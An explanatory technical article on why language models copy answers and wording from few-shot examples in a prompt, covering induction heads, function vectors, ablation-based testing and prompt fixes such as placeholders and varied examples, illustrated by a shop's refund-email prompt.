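# Reducing unwanted copying of prompt examples by language models

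## How language models copy from examples in the prompt

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece from the text so far. Users steer it with a prompt, which often includes examples of the task, either sample inputs with their outputs or sample outputs alone. Most models do a task better with a few examples than without, even though the examples don't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. This improvement is called in-context learning. However, models sometimes copy an example's answer or a run of its words when the new case needs something different. Engineers can try to reduce this copying at several points, from the wording of the prompt to the training of the model, but at each point they risk losing in-context learning too.

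### The refund email

Suppose a shop uses a language model to draft refund emails. The prompt contains three old emails as examples, followed by a new customer's request. All three promise the money "within 5 working days" because those customers paid by card. The new customer paid by bank transfer, and the request includes the lines "Order number: 48213" and "Refund term: 14 working days". The model writes a polite, well-organized email with the right order number, but it promises the money within 5 working days, as the examples do, instead of 14.

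This is a copying error, meaning a wrong answer identical to an answer in one of the examples. Verbatim reuse is the repetition of a run of words from an example, and it may be harmless. For example, the shop may well want its standard apology to appear word for word in every email.

Banning all copying would ruin this email, because the model has to copy the order number and the 14 exactly from the request. This part of the task is extractive, because the answer is already in the prompt and the model has to pick it out. The model also has to copy the layout (greeting, apology, refund paragraph, sign-off) from the samples. The sentence about this customer's cracked lamp isn't in any of the samples, so that part is abstractive, meaning the model must apply the pattern to write new words. The shop only wants to stop the model from copying the 5.

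### Tokens, logits and the residual stream

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A long number usually becomes several tokens, so 48213 might become "482" and "13". To predict the next token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Each token's probability is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the exponentials for the whole vocabulary. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities therefore depends only on the difference between their logits. If "5" has a logit 2 points higher than "14" after the word "within", it is about 7.4 times as likely. An intervention can make "14" the more likely token by reversing that difference, even if "5" keeps some probability.

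To compute the logits, the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something and adds the result to the vector. The running sum is usually called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all the layers read from it and write to it. After the last layer, the model converts the final sum into logits.

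Attention heads are one of the two kinds of component that do the adding. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. It computes a query at the current token and a key at every token available to it, and the better a key matches the query, the larger the share of attention that token receives. The head then carries over a mix of the information at those tokens, weighted by their shares. Elhage and colleagues stress that which tokens a head draws on is separable from what it takes from them.

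The feed-forward layers process each token separately. Their units, called neurons, respond to patterns in the token's vector and add to it. A neuron has no direct access to the sample emails, so only attention heads can carry the "5" to the end of the draft. Some neurons contribute to copying by strengthening the information that the heads bring.

Because each component's contribution is a term in a sum, researchers can remove one and see how the logits change. This is called ablation, and it usually means setting the component's output to zero or to its average. The resulting change in the logits can include more than the removed term, because later layers take the altered sum as input and their outputs change too.

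### The induction circuit

The best-understood copying mechanism is a pair of attention heads in different layers. Elhage and colleagues found it in a two-layer model with no feed-forward neurons, and Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then looked for it in 34 models of various sizes. Suppose a sample in the refund prompt contains "within 5 working days" and the new draft has just reached "within".

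1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at each position attends to the position just before it and adds information about that token. The vector at the sample's "5" now also encodes that "within" came before.
2. In a later layer, an induction head forms its query from the current token, "within". Its keys reflect each token's predecessor and not the token itself. The best match is therefore the sample's "5", and not the sample's "within".
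3. The induction head carries the content of "5" to the current position and adds it to the sum there, which raises the logit of "5".
4. If the model outputs "5", the process starts again from "5" and favours "working", then "days".

The general pattern is that a sequence [A][B] … [A] makes [B] more likely to come next. Models with a single layer have no induction heads because the second step depends on the result of the first. Copying tends to come in runs because, in the fourth step, one copied token sets up the match for the next.

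All three samples contain "within 5", so the head finds three matching positions, all holding "5". The literal circuit does not promote "14" in this way, because "14" follows "term:" in the request rather than "within". The same circuit is useful a line earlier, where the draft has reached "482" and the match in the request supplies "13".

Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads using a string of random tokens that appears twice. On the second pass, an induction head must attend to the token that came after the current one the first time (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Because the tokens are random, the model can't use ordinary knowledge of language to predict them. Olsson and colleagues also hypothesize that induction heads account for most in-context learning. The evidence for this is causal in small attention-only models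 and mainly correlational in large ones.

Large models also contain the circuit, but in a more complicated form. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces induction in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, on a prompt that mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with a second "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally". Some heads had marked the first "Sally" as a name that follows "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attended to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle information from the matching step, the model predicted generic aunt names instead.

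They had to act on roughly 3–10% of the heads to get this effect. With the attention of all other heads frozen, fewer than half as many were enough. Kamath and colleagues suspect that heads in later layers otherwise make up for the disabled ones, so switching off one head may not stop the model from producing the "5".

Matching can also be loose. In the same Claude model, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (*HeadVis*, 2026) found literal copying mostly in the early layers and looser matching in the middle ones. One head they examined matches line endings by sound. At "gleam" it attends to the line break after "dream" and makes another line break more likely. Only the matching is loose, and the head then simply copies. By the same logic, a draft that says "in" where the samples say "within" could still pick up the "5". *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) also distinguishes heads that copy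 tokens from heads that copy word meanings. A match isn't always necessary, since a token can become more likely merely because it appeared in the prompt, which researchers call contextual entrainment.

### Function vectors and task vectors

Literal induction can only return words already in the prompt, but models given examples do more. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) illustrates this with a prompt that pairs apple with red and lime with green, then gives corn. The model answers yellow, which is not in the prompt. Some mechanism in the model must therefore carry the rule from the examples to the new item without carrying the examples' words.

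To isolate what a model takes from the examples, Hendel and colleagues ran it on the examples plus a dummy item such as "plum", and saved the vector at the final arrow from an intermediate layer. They then ran the model on the new item without the examples and inserted the saved vector, which they call a task vector, in the same place. Across 18 simple tasks, the model kept around 80–90% of the accuracy it reached with examples in the prompt, while a run with neither examples nor vector reached only 10–20%. They also tried leaving examples of one task in the prompt and inserting the vector of another. With examples that turned verbs into the past tense and a vector for the "-ing" form, the model gave the correct "-ing" form 95% of the time.

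Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the task information to particular heads. They recorded each head's average output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples so they no longer showed a rule, and swapped in the averages one head at a time to see which heads restored the right answer. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the strongest heads, which are called function vector heads. They used ten such heads in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Adding the vector to prompts with no examples raised average accuracy over six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J, and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. These figures cover only questions that the model could answer correctly with ten examples.

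*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) contrasts function vectors, which are extracted from selected attention heads, with task vectors, which are extracted from the residual stream as a whole. The two kinds of vector seem to capture much the same thing. According to *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), both tend to be effective only at key tokens, such as the colon just before an answer.

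This evidence is encouraging for the refund email, but limited. Hendel and colleagues tested only tasks with one-token answers, and an email runs to a hundred tokens or more. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026) report in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* that fixed vectors fail on complex tasks where the output depends closely on details of the input. Task vectors can also favor particular words. When Hendel and colleagues converted the vector for naming capitals into vocabulary scores, the top tokens included "capital", but also "Paris", "Madrid" and "London".

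The three sample emails create a harder problem because they fit two rules equally well: "give the term stated in the request" and "always promise 5 days". *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a prompt's function vector, the model's internal summary of the task, is close to a weighted sum of one contribution per example. It also shows that function vector heads attend more to examples that fit only one rule. The summary built from these emails might therefore include the 5. In that case the error would come partly from the summary, and weakening the induction heads would not fully remove it.

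### Weakening the copying and keeping the task

The goal is to weaken the route that carries an example's words and keep the one that carries the task. Hiding the examples from every attention head can't do this, as an identity from Xiong and colleagues shows. For any head, output with examples = *w* × (output without attention to the examples) + *b*, where *w* is the share of attention that remains for the rest of the prompt and *b* is what the head takes from the examples. Hiding the examples sets *b* to zero in every head, which removes the unwanted "5" along with the wanted layout. An intervention therefore has to be selective about which heads it changes or what it removes from them.

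Whether such a selection exists depends on how much the induction heads and function vector heads overlap. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared them in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, taking the top 2% of heads on each measure. In seven models no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%, which suggests that the groups are separate. But in most of the models the function vector heads also ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads ranked about as high on the function vector measure. A head can also do unrelated things. Luger and colleagues describe one that links the two halves of a year, joins the pieces of long words and helps to track line width.

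There are five places to intervene, and they differ in the access they require.

| Place | What changes | Access needed | In the refund email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The wording or choice of examples | Control of the prompt text | Replace "5" in the samples with a blank |
| Logits | The scores, just before the model's next token | A service that exposes or adjusts scores, or a copy of the model | Lower the score of "5" after "within" |
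| Attention heads | The output of chosen heads during a run | The weights, and software that can alter internal values | Weaken heads that bring over the "5" |
| Neurons | Chosen units, which engineers set to zero | The weights, and data for finding the units | Remove units that strengthen repetition |
| Training | The weights as a whole | The weights, training data and computing power | Train on cases where the samples' figure is wrong |

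Customers of a hosted model often control only the prompt, though some also have limited influence over the logits. A rule applied to the logits treats a "5" from a sample and a "5" from the customer's own request the same, because the logits do not show where a token came from. Inside the model, the two come from different positions in the prompt, so an intervention there can in principle block one and allow the other.

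## How to test an intervention for benefit and damage

Weakening copying in the refund model is meant to remove the wrong "5" from the drafts without losing the order number, the 14, the layout or the model's ability to learn from samples. A fair trial therefore measures both benefit and damage, comparing the same model on the same prompts with and without the intervention.

### Marking what the model may reuse

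Before the first run, someone has to mark which text in each prompt should not be copied and which text the output must contain. If the model is writing customer emails, the old customers' names, order numbers and refund terms must not reappear just because they appear in the samples. The output must contain the field labels and the new customer's details, especially if other software reads the emails. Without these marks, a count of words shared with the samples would include every correct greeting as an error, and an intervention that broke the layout would look like a success.

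The test set needs some card payments, because wording that is wrong for a bank transfer can be right for a card payment. For example, an email to a new customer who paid by card should say "within 5 working days". A crude ban on "5" would pass every bank-transfer case but fail the card cases.

*Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning* (Ali, Wolf and Titov, 2026) counts copying errors automatically by comparing each wrong output with the examples' answers. For an email, the engineer would make this comparison field by field.

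Some wrong answers match an example by accident. Ali and colleagues have models count the vowels in words, with counts from 1 to 8, and exclude the right count from the examples' answers. A model guessing at random among the seven wrong counts would seem to copy 1/7 of the time (14%) with one example and 2/7 of the time (29%) with two examples that have different answers. For Bloom 560M, a small open model, copying made up 75% of errors with one example but only 39% with two. The 75% is far above chance, but the 39% isn't, particularly since real guesses probably cluster on common counts such as 2 and 3.

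### Five measurements

The engineer takes each of these before and after the intervention:

1. Copying errors, as a number out of all queries.
2. Accuracy on abstractive tasks, such as naming the capital of a new country.
3. Accuracy on extractive tasks, such as finding the order number.
4. The gain of few-shot prompting (with a few examples) over zero-shot prompting (with none).
5. General ability, including prediction of ordinary text and retrieval from long prompts.

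Abstractive and extractive accuracy need separate scores because an intervention can reduce one much more than the other. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023) reports the effect of removing feed-forward layers from models. Accuracy fell on an abstractive task but held up on an extractive one, even after the removal of a large proportion of these layers. A trial with only extractive tasks would have missed most of that damage.

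The few-shot gain, which is the score with examples minus the score without them, matters because a model may already know a task. Suppose it scores 75% with examples and 40% without, a gain of 35 points. If the intervention lowers only the score with examples, to 60%, the model has lost 15 points of in-context learning. If the scores fall to 60% and 25%, the gain is still 35 points, but the damage is more general. Reduced copying can't explain the drop from 40% to 25%, because a prompt without examples has no example answers to copy.

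Another run with the examples' answers shuffled helps separate the effect of the rule from that of the format. On Todd and colleagues' six main tasks, shuffled examples raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 39.1%. The model could answer all of these questions correctly with ten unshuffled examples, so about a third of the gain came without a consistent rule, presumably because the shuffled examples still showed what kind of answer to give.

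For ordinary text, the usual measure is perplexity, where lower is better. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

Ordinary text contains a lot of repetition. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Hapax without any loss on tokens that an induction head could predict from an earlier repetition, which excluded 31.7% of the training tokens. An intervention against copying will tend to raise the loss on such tokens even if it does no other harm. This is one reason loss-based measures and few-shot accuracy can give conflicting results for the same model, so it makes sense to compute perplexity separately for repeated sequences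 and for everything else.

### A worked example

Suppose the engineer runs 200 refund queries and gets these results:

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 150 | 150 |
| Copying error | 30 | 5 |
| Other error | 20 | 45 |

Copying errors fell from 30 to 5, but accuracy stayed at 75%, so just as many customers get a wrong email.

Copying errors fell from 60% to 10% of all errors, which looks even better. Ali and colleagues report this share for one of their tests, but it is not very informative unless accuracy is reported with it. The share can also make an improvement look like damage. If total errors had fallen from 50 to 15 and copying errors from 30 to 10, the share would have risen from 60% to 67%, even though the model got 35 more emails right.

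The totals in the table have at least two possible explanations. Perhaps 25 emails that used to promise 5 days now promise 10, which is also wrong. Or perhaps the intervention corrected those 25 emails and broke 25 others that had been right, for instance by garbling their order numbers. The intervention is useless to the shop in the first case, but it might be worth keeping in the second if the engineer can find out what causes the new errors and prevent them.

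To tell these apart, the engineer has to record the result for each query before and after the intervention and compare the two. McNemar's test is designed for such pairs. *In-Context Learning Without Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the Hapax work, used it to compare models on each task. The test uses only the queries that changed between right and wrong. If *b* queries improved and *c* got worse, the statistic is (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. With 25 corrected and 25 broken, the statistic is 0. With 25 corrected and 10 broken, it is 225/35, or about 6.4, which is decent evidence of a real improvement.

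### Test sets for copying, rules and retrieval

Todd and colleagues' suite covers both abstractive and extractive tasks. In the abstractive tasks, which include the following, the model gives antonyms, translates single words, forms past tenses, names capitals, and classifies the sentiment of film reviews. In the extractive tasks, it picks the first or last item from a list of three or five, finds the one fruit in a list of animals, or identifies the person, place or organization named in a news sentence. The researchers kept only news sentences with a single correct candidate.

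They also compared the model's accuracy on each task with a simple baseline. The baseline is 1/5 for tasks with a list of five items, and for most other tasks it is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. When they searched for function vector heads, they left out abstractive tasks on which the model couldn't beat this baseline with ten examples. The same filter is useful when testing an intervention for damage, because the intervention can't reduce an ability the model doesn't have.

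The suite's main weakness for the refund email is its scoring, because Todd and colleagues check only the first token of a multi-token answer. A draft with the correct "482" followed by "77" instead of "13" would pass.

The ICLEval benchmark (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) has 2,040 items in 12 tasks, and most of the tasks require an exact match of the whole answer. In the 290 exact-copying items, the model completes a string that appeared earlier in a passage, or looks up a key in a list and returns the text stored under it. The strings are random-looking codes such as "521351caba13f591", so the model can't rely on what it knows about the world. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that a model may fail ordinary few-shot benchmarks because it lacks the knowledge, not because it can't learn from examples.

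The other 1,750 items test rule learning. The model has to work out from a few examples how to convert a table to another format, reorder words, remove duplicates or transform a list of numbers. These tasks aren't necessarily abstractive, since the answer to a reordering item consists entirely of words from the new input. An intervention that discouraged all reuse of the prompt would therefore do badly on both halves of the benchmark.

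The lookup task is especially informative because Chen and colleagues distinguish errors where the model returns text stored under a different key from errors where it makes up a string that is nowhere in the list. If an intervention turns the first kind of error into the second, the model has become worse at copying and no better at choosing what to copy. Chen and colleagues also found that adding more similar keys lowers accuracy, so an engineer can add them when the task is too easy for a model.

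It is safer to report the score for each category separately, because a combined score can hide a loss of copying ability. *When Context Misleads* (2026) uses the share of all 2,040 items that a model gets right. Only 14% of the items test exact copying, so a model that lost that ability completely would drop by at most 14 points. Chen and colleagues' own average gives equal weight to six categories, two of them for copying, so the same loss could lower it by up to 33 points.

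Comparisons between different models can mislead. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, scored 0.89 on completing strings, against 0.64 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how each model's tokenizer splits the strings. Comparing the same model before and after the intervention avoids this problem.

ICLEval's longest prompts have only about 2,100 tokens, so retrieval from long documents needs a separate test. In the simplest kind, the model must find one sentence hidden among many essays. RULER, a benchmark by Hsieh and colleagues (2024), adds tasks with several keys, several values for one key, or several questions at once. Ali and colleagues used eight of its retrieval tasks, with prompts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens.

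How much these tests can reveal depends on the length of the prompt. Before any change, Llama 3.1 scored 99.9% on the RULER tasks at 4,000 tokens and 92.6% at 128,000. A model can probably lose some skill and still answer nearly every short prompt correctly, so results for long prompts should be reported separately. A test that is too hard is not useful either, because the model already fails it before the change. In Ali and colleagues' simpler hidden-sentence test, the unmodified Llama 2 7B found almost nothing beyond about 4,400 tokens. Similarly, GPT-2 Small scored 21–24% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. That is no better than guessing, so stable scores would not show that the model is undamaged.

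### Controls

If switching off 20 attention heads reduces copying, that alone doesn't show they were the right heads, since switching off any 20 might have done the same. The control is to switch off 20 heads chosen at random, preferably from the same layers, and to repeat this with several random choices.

Ali and colleagues used random removal of neurons as a control. Given one example of capitalizing a letter, GPT-2 Small got 24% of cases right. Its accuracy rose to 53% after they removed the neurons they suspected of copying, and to 34% after they instead removed the same percentage of neurons at random. About 10 points of the 29-point gain may therefore have nothing to do with the choice of neurons. In most of their other comparisons, random removal changed little.

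A second control is to tune the intervention on one task and test it on others. Ali and colleagues used 300 vowel-counting prompts to rank neurons and another 100 to choose where to prune and how much, trying 1% to 10% in every block of the model. They then tested the best setting on tasks they had not used to choose it. In a model with 24 blocks, this search covers at least 240 settings, so the best one will score well on the 100 prompts partly by luck, but that luck does not inflate its results on the other tasks.

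The third control is to test the model with examples that never share the correct answer. If a task has few possible answers, the correct one will often be among the examples' answers, and a model can score points by copying it. An intervention that stops the copying then loses those points, which looks like damage to in-context learning. Sahin and colleagues therefore added a second test with no shared answers. In the standard test, Hapax and an ordinary model differed significantly on 22 abstractive tasks, and Hapax did better on 13 of them. In the second test, they differed significantly on 28, and Hapax did better on 26. Switching to the second test changed the ordinary model's accuracy by 4.7% on average and that of Hapax by 0.8%.

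This control doesn't suit tasks with only two answers. If the right answer is "positive" and the examples must exclude it, every example is labeled "negative" and the prompt never shows the alternative. Ali and colleagues instead used equal numbers of positive and negative examples in one of their tests. Even then, a wrong choice between the two labels always matches some example and counts as a copying error, so the number of copying errors gives no information beyond accuracy.

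### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

When an intervention switches off part of a model, the estimated damage also depends on what replaces that part's output. Researchers can replace it with zero (zero ablation), its average value (mean ablation), or the output the same part produced for a different input (resampling).

Suppose one number in a head's output is usually about 4, and on the refund prompt it is 5. Zero ablation replaces the 5 with 0, which also removes a constant part that later layers may need to work normally. Mean ablation replaces it with 4, which removes only the 1 that was specific to this prompt. Resampling might replace it with 7, which adds information about some other text.

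Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared these methods on single numbers within the heads' outputs, which they call attention neurons. They also tried a fourth method, peak ablation, which puts in the neuron's most common value. Mistral 7B, an open model, predicted the next token correctly 60% of the time. With a random half of its attention neurons ablated, the average results over three random choices were:

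| Replacement | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common value (peak) | 51% |
| Average (mean) | 50% |
| Zero | 48% |
| Output for another input (resampling) | 18–27% |

The estimated contribution of the same neurons therefore ranges from 9 to 42 points. Pochinkov and colleagues suggest that ablation does harm both by removing information and by giving later layers values unlike those they normally receive. Resampling probably did more damage here than it usually would, because the replacement inputs were random characters, random tokens or unrelated generated text. Researchers who study one task usually resample from a similar prompt.

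Mean ablation can mislead if the average is taken over the wrong texts. If the engineer averages a head's output over refund prompts whose samples all say "within 5 working days", the average may still contain the "5", and the ablation won't remove it. The same problem affects function vector heads, because their average outputs on prompts for one task make up the function vector. Replacing the heads' outputs with those averages would keep the task information and make the heads look unnecessary. Şahin and colleagues avoided this by averaging over 10,000 samples of general text.

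Zero ablation is the relevant test for an engineer who plans to delete neurons or heads permanently, because deleted components contribute zero in the finished model. Mean ablation over general text is better for measuring what a component contributes on a particular prompt. In either case, the random control has to use the same replacement as the targeted ablation. Otherwise, the difference between their results could come from the replacement method rather than the choice of components.

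## Rewriting or replacing the examples in the prompt

Changing the prompt is the easiest intervention. In the refund prompt, several cues favor the wrong "5". It appears in the samples, it always follows "within", it is the same number in all three samples, and the samples fit the rule "always promise 5 days". An engineer can remove these cues gradually, starting with changes that keep nearly all the sample text and ending with a prompt that has no samples.

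### Telling the model not to copy

Most people will first try adding an instruction not to copy the examples, which leaves every cue in the prompt. *ISACL* (2025), a paper on leaks of copyrighted training data, includes a prompt with several sample stories and a typical instruction to write a new one "without copying the examples". The paper does not test the effect of that phrase.

The closest evidence comes from experiments that forbid a particular word. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) analyzes cases where a model used a word despite an instruction not to. In 39.9% of these failures, the instruction lowered the word's probability by more than 10 percentage points, but not by enough. In 32.9% it made little difference, and in the other 27% naming the word made it more likely. The paper suggests forbidding a category, such as "any cities", rather than a specific word, such as "Paris".

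*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) compares a forbidden concept with one that the prompt only mentions and one that it leaves out. The forbidden concept was harder to recover from the model's internal vectors than the mentioned one, but far easier than the absent one. This suggests that deleting the "5" from the samples should work better than forbidding it. It is less clear how often forbidden words reach the finished text. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) reports that forbidding a word can raise its probability, but it tested single English words, not complete responses.

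A ban on "5 working days" would also be wrong for customers who paid by card. Anthropic's current guide for Claude models, *Prompting best practices*, recommends telling the model what to do instead of what not to do. For the refund email, the instruction could be "Take the order number and refund term from the request, and use the samples only for layout and tone." This wording doesn't mention a forbidden value and is right for both kinds of payment.

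Developers of voice models recommend a different instruction for repeated phrases. OpenAI's *Realtime Prompting Guide* (2026) warns that the model may overuse sample phrases and suggests a variety rule, such as "Do not repeat the same sentence twice." In OpenAI's demonstration, the model kept answering "Got it" until OpenAI added the rule, and then it varied its confirmations. xAI's *Speech to Speech API* documentation gives similar advice. OpenAI also recommends listing the legal or brand phrases that must stay unchanged, which would include the shop's standard apology.

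That list matters more with models that follow instructions closely. In its guide to the newer gpt-realtime-2, OpenAI warns that the model may follow the exact wording of a broad rule over what the developer intended. If told never to repeat anything from the samples, such a model might change the field labels that the shop's other software needs.

### Varying the examples

If the samples differ, they no longer all support the same wrong answer. The shop could vary the wording, so that only one sample has the refund term after "within", while the others say "the refund takes" or "expect the money in". An induction head then has one match for "within" instead of three. The shop could also vary the cases. If one sample customer paid by bank transfer and had to wait 14 days, "always promise 5 days" no longer fits the samples.

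It makes sense to vary both the wording and the cases. Three differently worded emails can still all promise 5 days, which would leave the wrong rule intact. If only the cases varied, there would still be three matches for "within", though they would now promote different numbers. The layout should stay the same, since the shop wants the model to copy it.

Model developers give much the same advice, though it is practical guidance rather than experimental evidence. Anthropic recommends examples that cover edge cases and vary enough to keep the model from picking up unintended patterns. Its *Best practices for prompt engineering for 2026* adds that recent models pay very close attention to the details of examples. Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* recommends varied examples with consistent formatting and clear instructions, and warns that too many examples can make a model overfit,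 or follow them too closely.

Examples can also build up without anyone choosing them. Yichao Ji of Manus, which makes an AI agent for multi-step computer tasks, describes this in the post *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (2025). The agent's past actions and their results stay in its context, where they work like examples. Ji found that when the agent reviewed a batch of 20 résumés, it often repeated similar actions because its context was full of them. It then drifted, overgeneralized or sometimes made things up. Manus now adds small variations to the record of actions and results, such as different templates, alternative phrasing and slight changes in order. Ji gives no figures for how much this helps.

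Changing the examples between requests can make a model more expensive to run. Many services store their computations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when the next prompt begins the same way. Changing a single token prevents reuse from that point on. At the prices Ji quotes for Claude Sonnet, a million input tokens cost $0.30 with reuse and $3 without. The shop should therefore write one varied set of examples and keep it, rather than shuffle them for every customer.

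Including a bad sample marked as wrong, such as an email that promises 5 days for a bank transfer, is risky, at least with a small model. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that small models tended to repeat a failed action that was in their context. In four models with 0.14 to 0.6 billion parameters, it attributes 71–91% of this effect to the action's presence alone. Ji, however, recommends leaving an agent's failed actions in the context because the agent then becomes less likely to repeat them. The difference may be due to model size, since Manus uses much larger models.

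### Replacing details with placeholders

Varied samples still contain a 5 somewhere. If the engineer replaces the 5 with a placeholder such as REFUND_TERM, attention heads can't copy the 5 from the samples, and it can't become more likely just by appearing in them.

The placeholder should appear in both the sample request ("Refund term: REFUND_TERM working days") and the sample email ("within REFUND_TERM working days"). The samples then show where the number comes from and no longer match the rule "always promise 5 days". *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) recommends naming placeholders by role, such as RECIPIENT_NAME or DEADLINE, using the same names throughout the prompt, and keeping details such as tone and audience. These rules are meant to protect private data, but they also suit the refund samples.

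The main risk is that the model learns less from examples without real values. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, tested this on chain-of-thought prompts, whose examples contain written reasoning before each answer. They replaced numbers, dates or other details with placeholders, and in a separate test with unusual values, such as decimals in problems about toys or dates after the year 3000. The table shows the share of problems that PaLM-62B, a Google model, solved:

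| Task | Examples without reasoning | Reasoning with ordinary values | Reasoning with placeholders | Reasoning with unusual values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math word problems | 10.1% | 27.4% | 25.7% | 28.2% |
| Judging sentences about sports | 71.1% | 93.7% | 92.1% | 79.7% |
| Date calculations | 31.6% | 45.2% | 37.4% | 44.5% |
| Sorting numbers | 46.0% | 60.6% | 61.8% | 80.0% |

With placeholders, the math examples kept about 90% of the gain from reasoning, but the date examples kept only 43%. A likely reason is that the math examples used a different Greek letter for each quantity, while the date examples used the word DATE for both today and tomorrow. The date examples therefore no longer showed that the two dates differ or how to write them. Examples with dates after the year 3000 showed both and kept nearly all of the gain.

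Replacing too many details in the examples can be worse than leaving out the reasoning. The sports result in the table comes from replacing only the activity. When Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh also replaced the athlete, the score fell to 53%, below the 71% for examples without reasoning. Deleting the details instead of replacing them also removed the gain from reasoning. The shop should therefore use separate names for separate values, such as ORDER_DATE and REFUND_DATE, and keep any details that don't cause copying errors.

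These results are from 2022 models and measure accuracy, not copying. A placeholder creates a new copying risk, because an induction head now makes "REFUND_TERM" more likely after "within". The customer might read that the money will arrive "within REFUND_TERM working days". This looks worse than a wrong number but is easier to catch, because the shop's software can search each draft for placeholder names before sending it.

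The alternative is a made-up number, which shows the model what kind of value to write. But if the model copies a made-up 9, it may go unnoticed. An absurd value such as 999 has some of the advantages of both, because it still looks like a number and software can easily find it.

Placeholders don't suit every part of the email. If FAULT_DESCRIPTION replaces the sentence about a broken vase, the samples no longer show how much detail to give or how sorry to sound. The model would then have to guess the style of the new email's sentence about a cracked lamp.

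### Choosing less similar examples and changing their labels

Shops with many old emails may use software to pick the ones most similar to each new request as examples. If a customer complains about a cracked lamp, all three examples might be about cracked lamps. Similar examples often improve accuracy, but they also encourage copying.

In *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) tested an extreme case in which one of the examples was identical to the customer review that the model had to classify. GPT-J gave the example's label 91% of the time when that label was right and 74% of the time when it was wrong. The larger GPT-NeoX repeated the wrong label 82% of the time. They call this the copying effect.

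Their method, Z-ICL, is for tasks with no labeled examples, so it makes up its own:

1. Software searches a large text collection for the 16 sentences most similar to the new input.
2. It replaces each of them with a neighboring sentence from the same text. The topic and style are usually similar, but the sentence is less close to the new input.
3. It gives each sentence a random label, written as a synonym. If the model must choose between "great" and "terrible", the examples say "good" or "bad".
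4. The model then chooses between the original labels, "great" and "terrible".

The second step removes the close resemblance to the new input, and the third removes the exact words that the model could copy as its answer. The table shows GPT-J's average accuracy with one of the two scoring methods that Lyu and colleagues used:

| Examples in the prompt | Six datasets from domains in the text collection | Three datasets from other domains |
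|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 51.3% |
| Most similar sentences, random original labels | 58.5% | 56.3% |
| Z-ICL | 65.8% | 67.7% |
| Real examples with correct labels | 67.9% | 72.6% |

On the first six datasets, using the most similar sentences with random labels as examples worked worse than using no examples. With both changes, the made-up examples came within about two points of real ones.

Lyu and colleagues also tried unrelated words as labels. These worked better than the original labels but not as well as synonyms, so the model benefited both from changing the labels and from keeping their meaning. To check that copying was the problem, they switched off the attention heads most responsible for it. Accuracy rose most with the nearest sentences and least with the neighboring ones. It rose much less when the labels were synonyms, apparently because there was less copying to prevent.

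In the refund email, similarity matters most where it affects the answer. Software that picks examples by payment method would choose ones with the right refund term for the new customer, whether or not they mention lamps. Choosing at random from a wider pool may help too. Lyu and colleagues also got good results when they picked 16 sentences at random from the 4,096 most similar.

Synonyms are less useful when the model is writing an email. In Z-ICL, the model can't copy a synonym such as "good" from the examples because it must choose one of the original labels. An email has no such restriction, so if a sample says "one working week" instead of "5 working days", the model can copy the new phrase. Lyu and colleagues tested Z-ICL only on single-sentence classification.

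### Replacing the examples with a rule or a schema

The shop could remove the samples and describe the email instead: "Greet the customer by name, apologize for the fault, give the order number and refund term exactly as in the request, and sign off." The prompt then contains the 14 but no sample with a 5. The description also specifies which of the two possible rules the model should follow.

Removing examples sometimes improves accuracy even when nothing replaces them. *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026) compares GPT-5.2's accuracy on scientific problems with no examples and with ten plain input-output examples. The examples lowered accuracy from 88.3% to 72.7% in economics and from 66.0% to 59.8% in chemistry, but raised it from 55.3% to 68.7% in geography. They made little difference in physics and biology. An engineer should therefore test the prompt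 without examples before trying to improve the examples.

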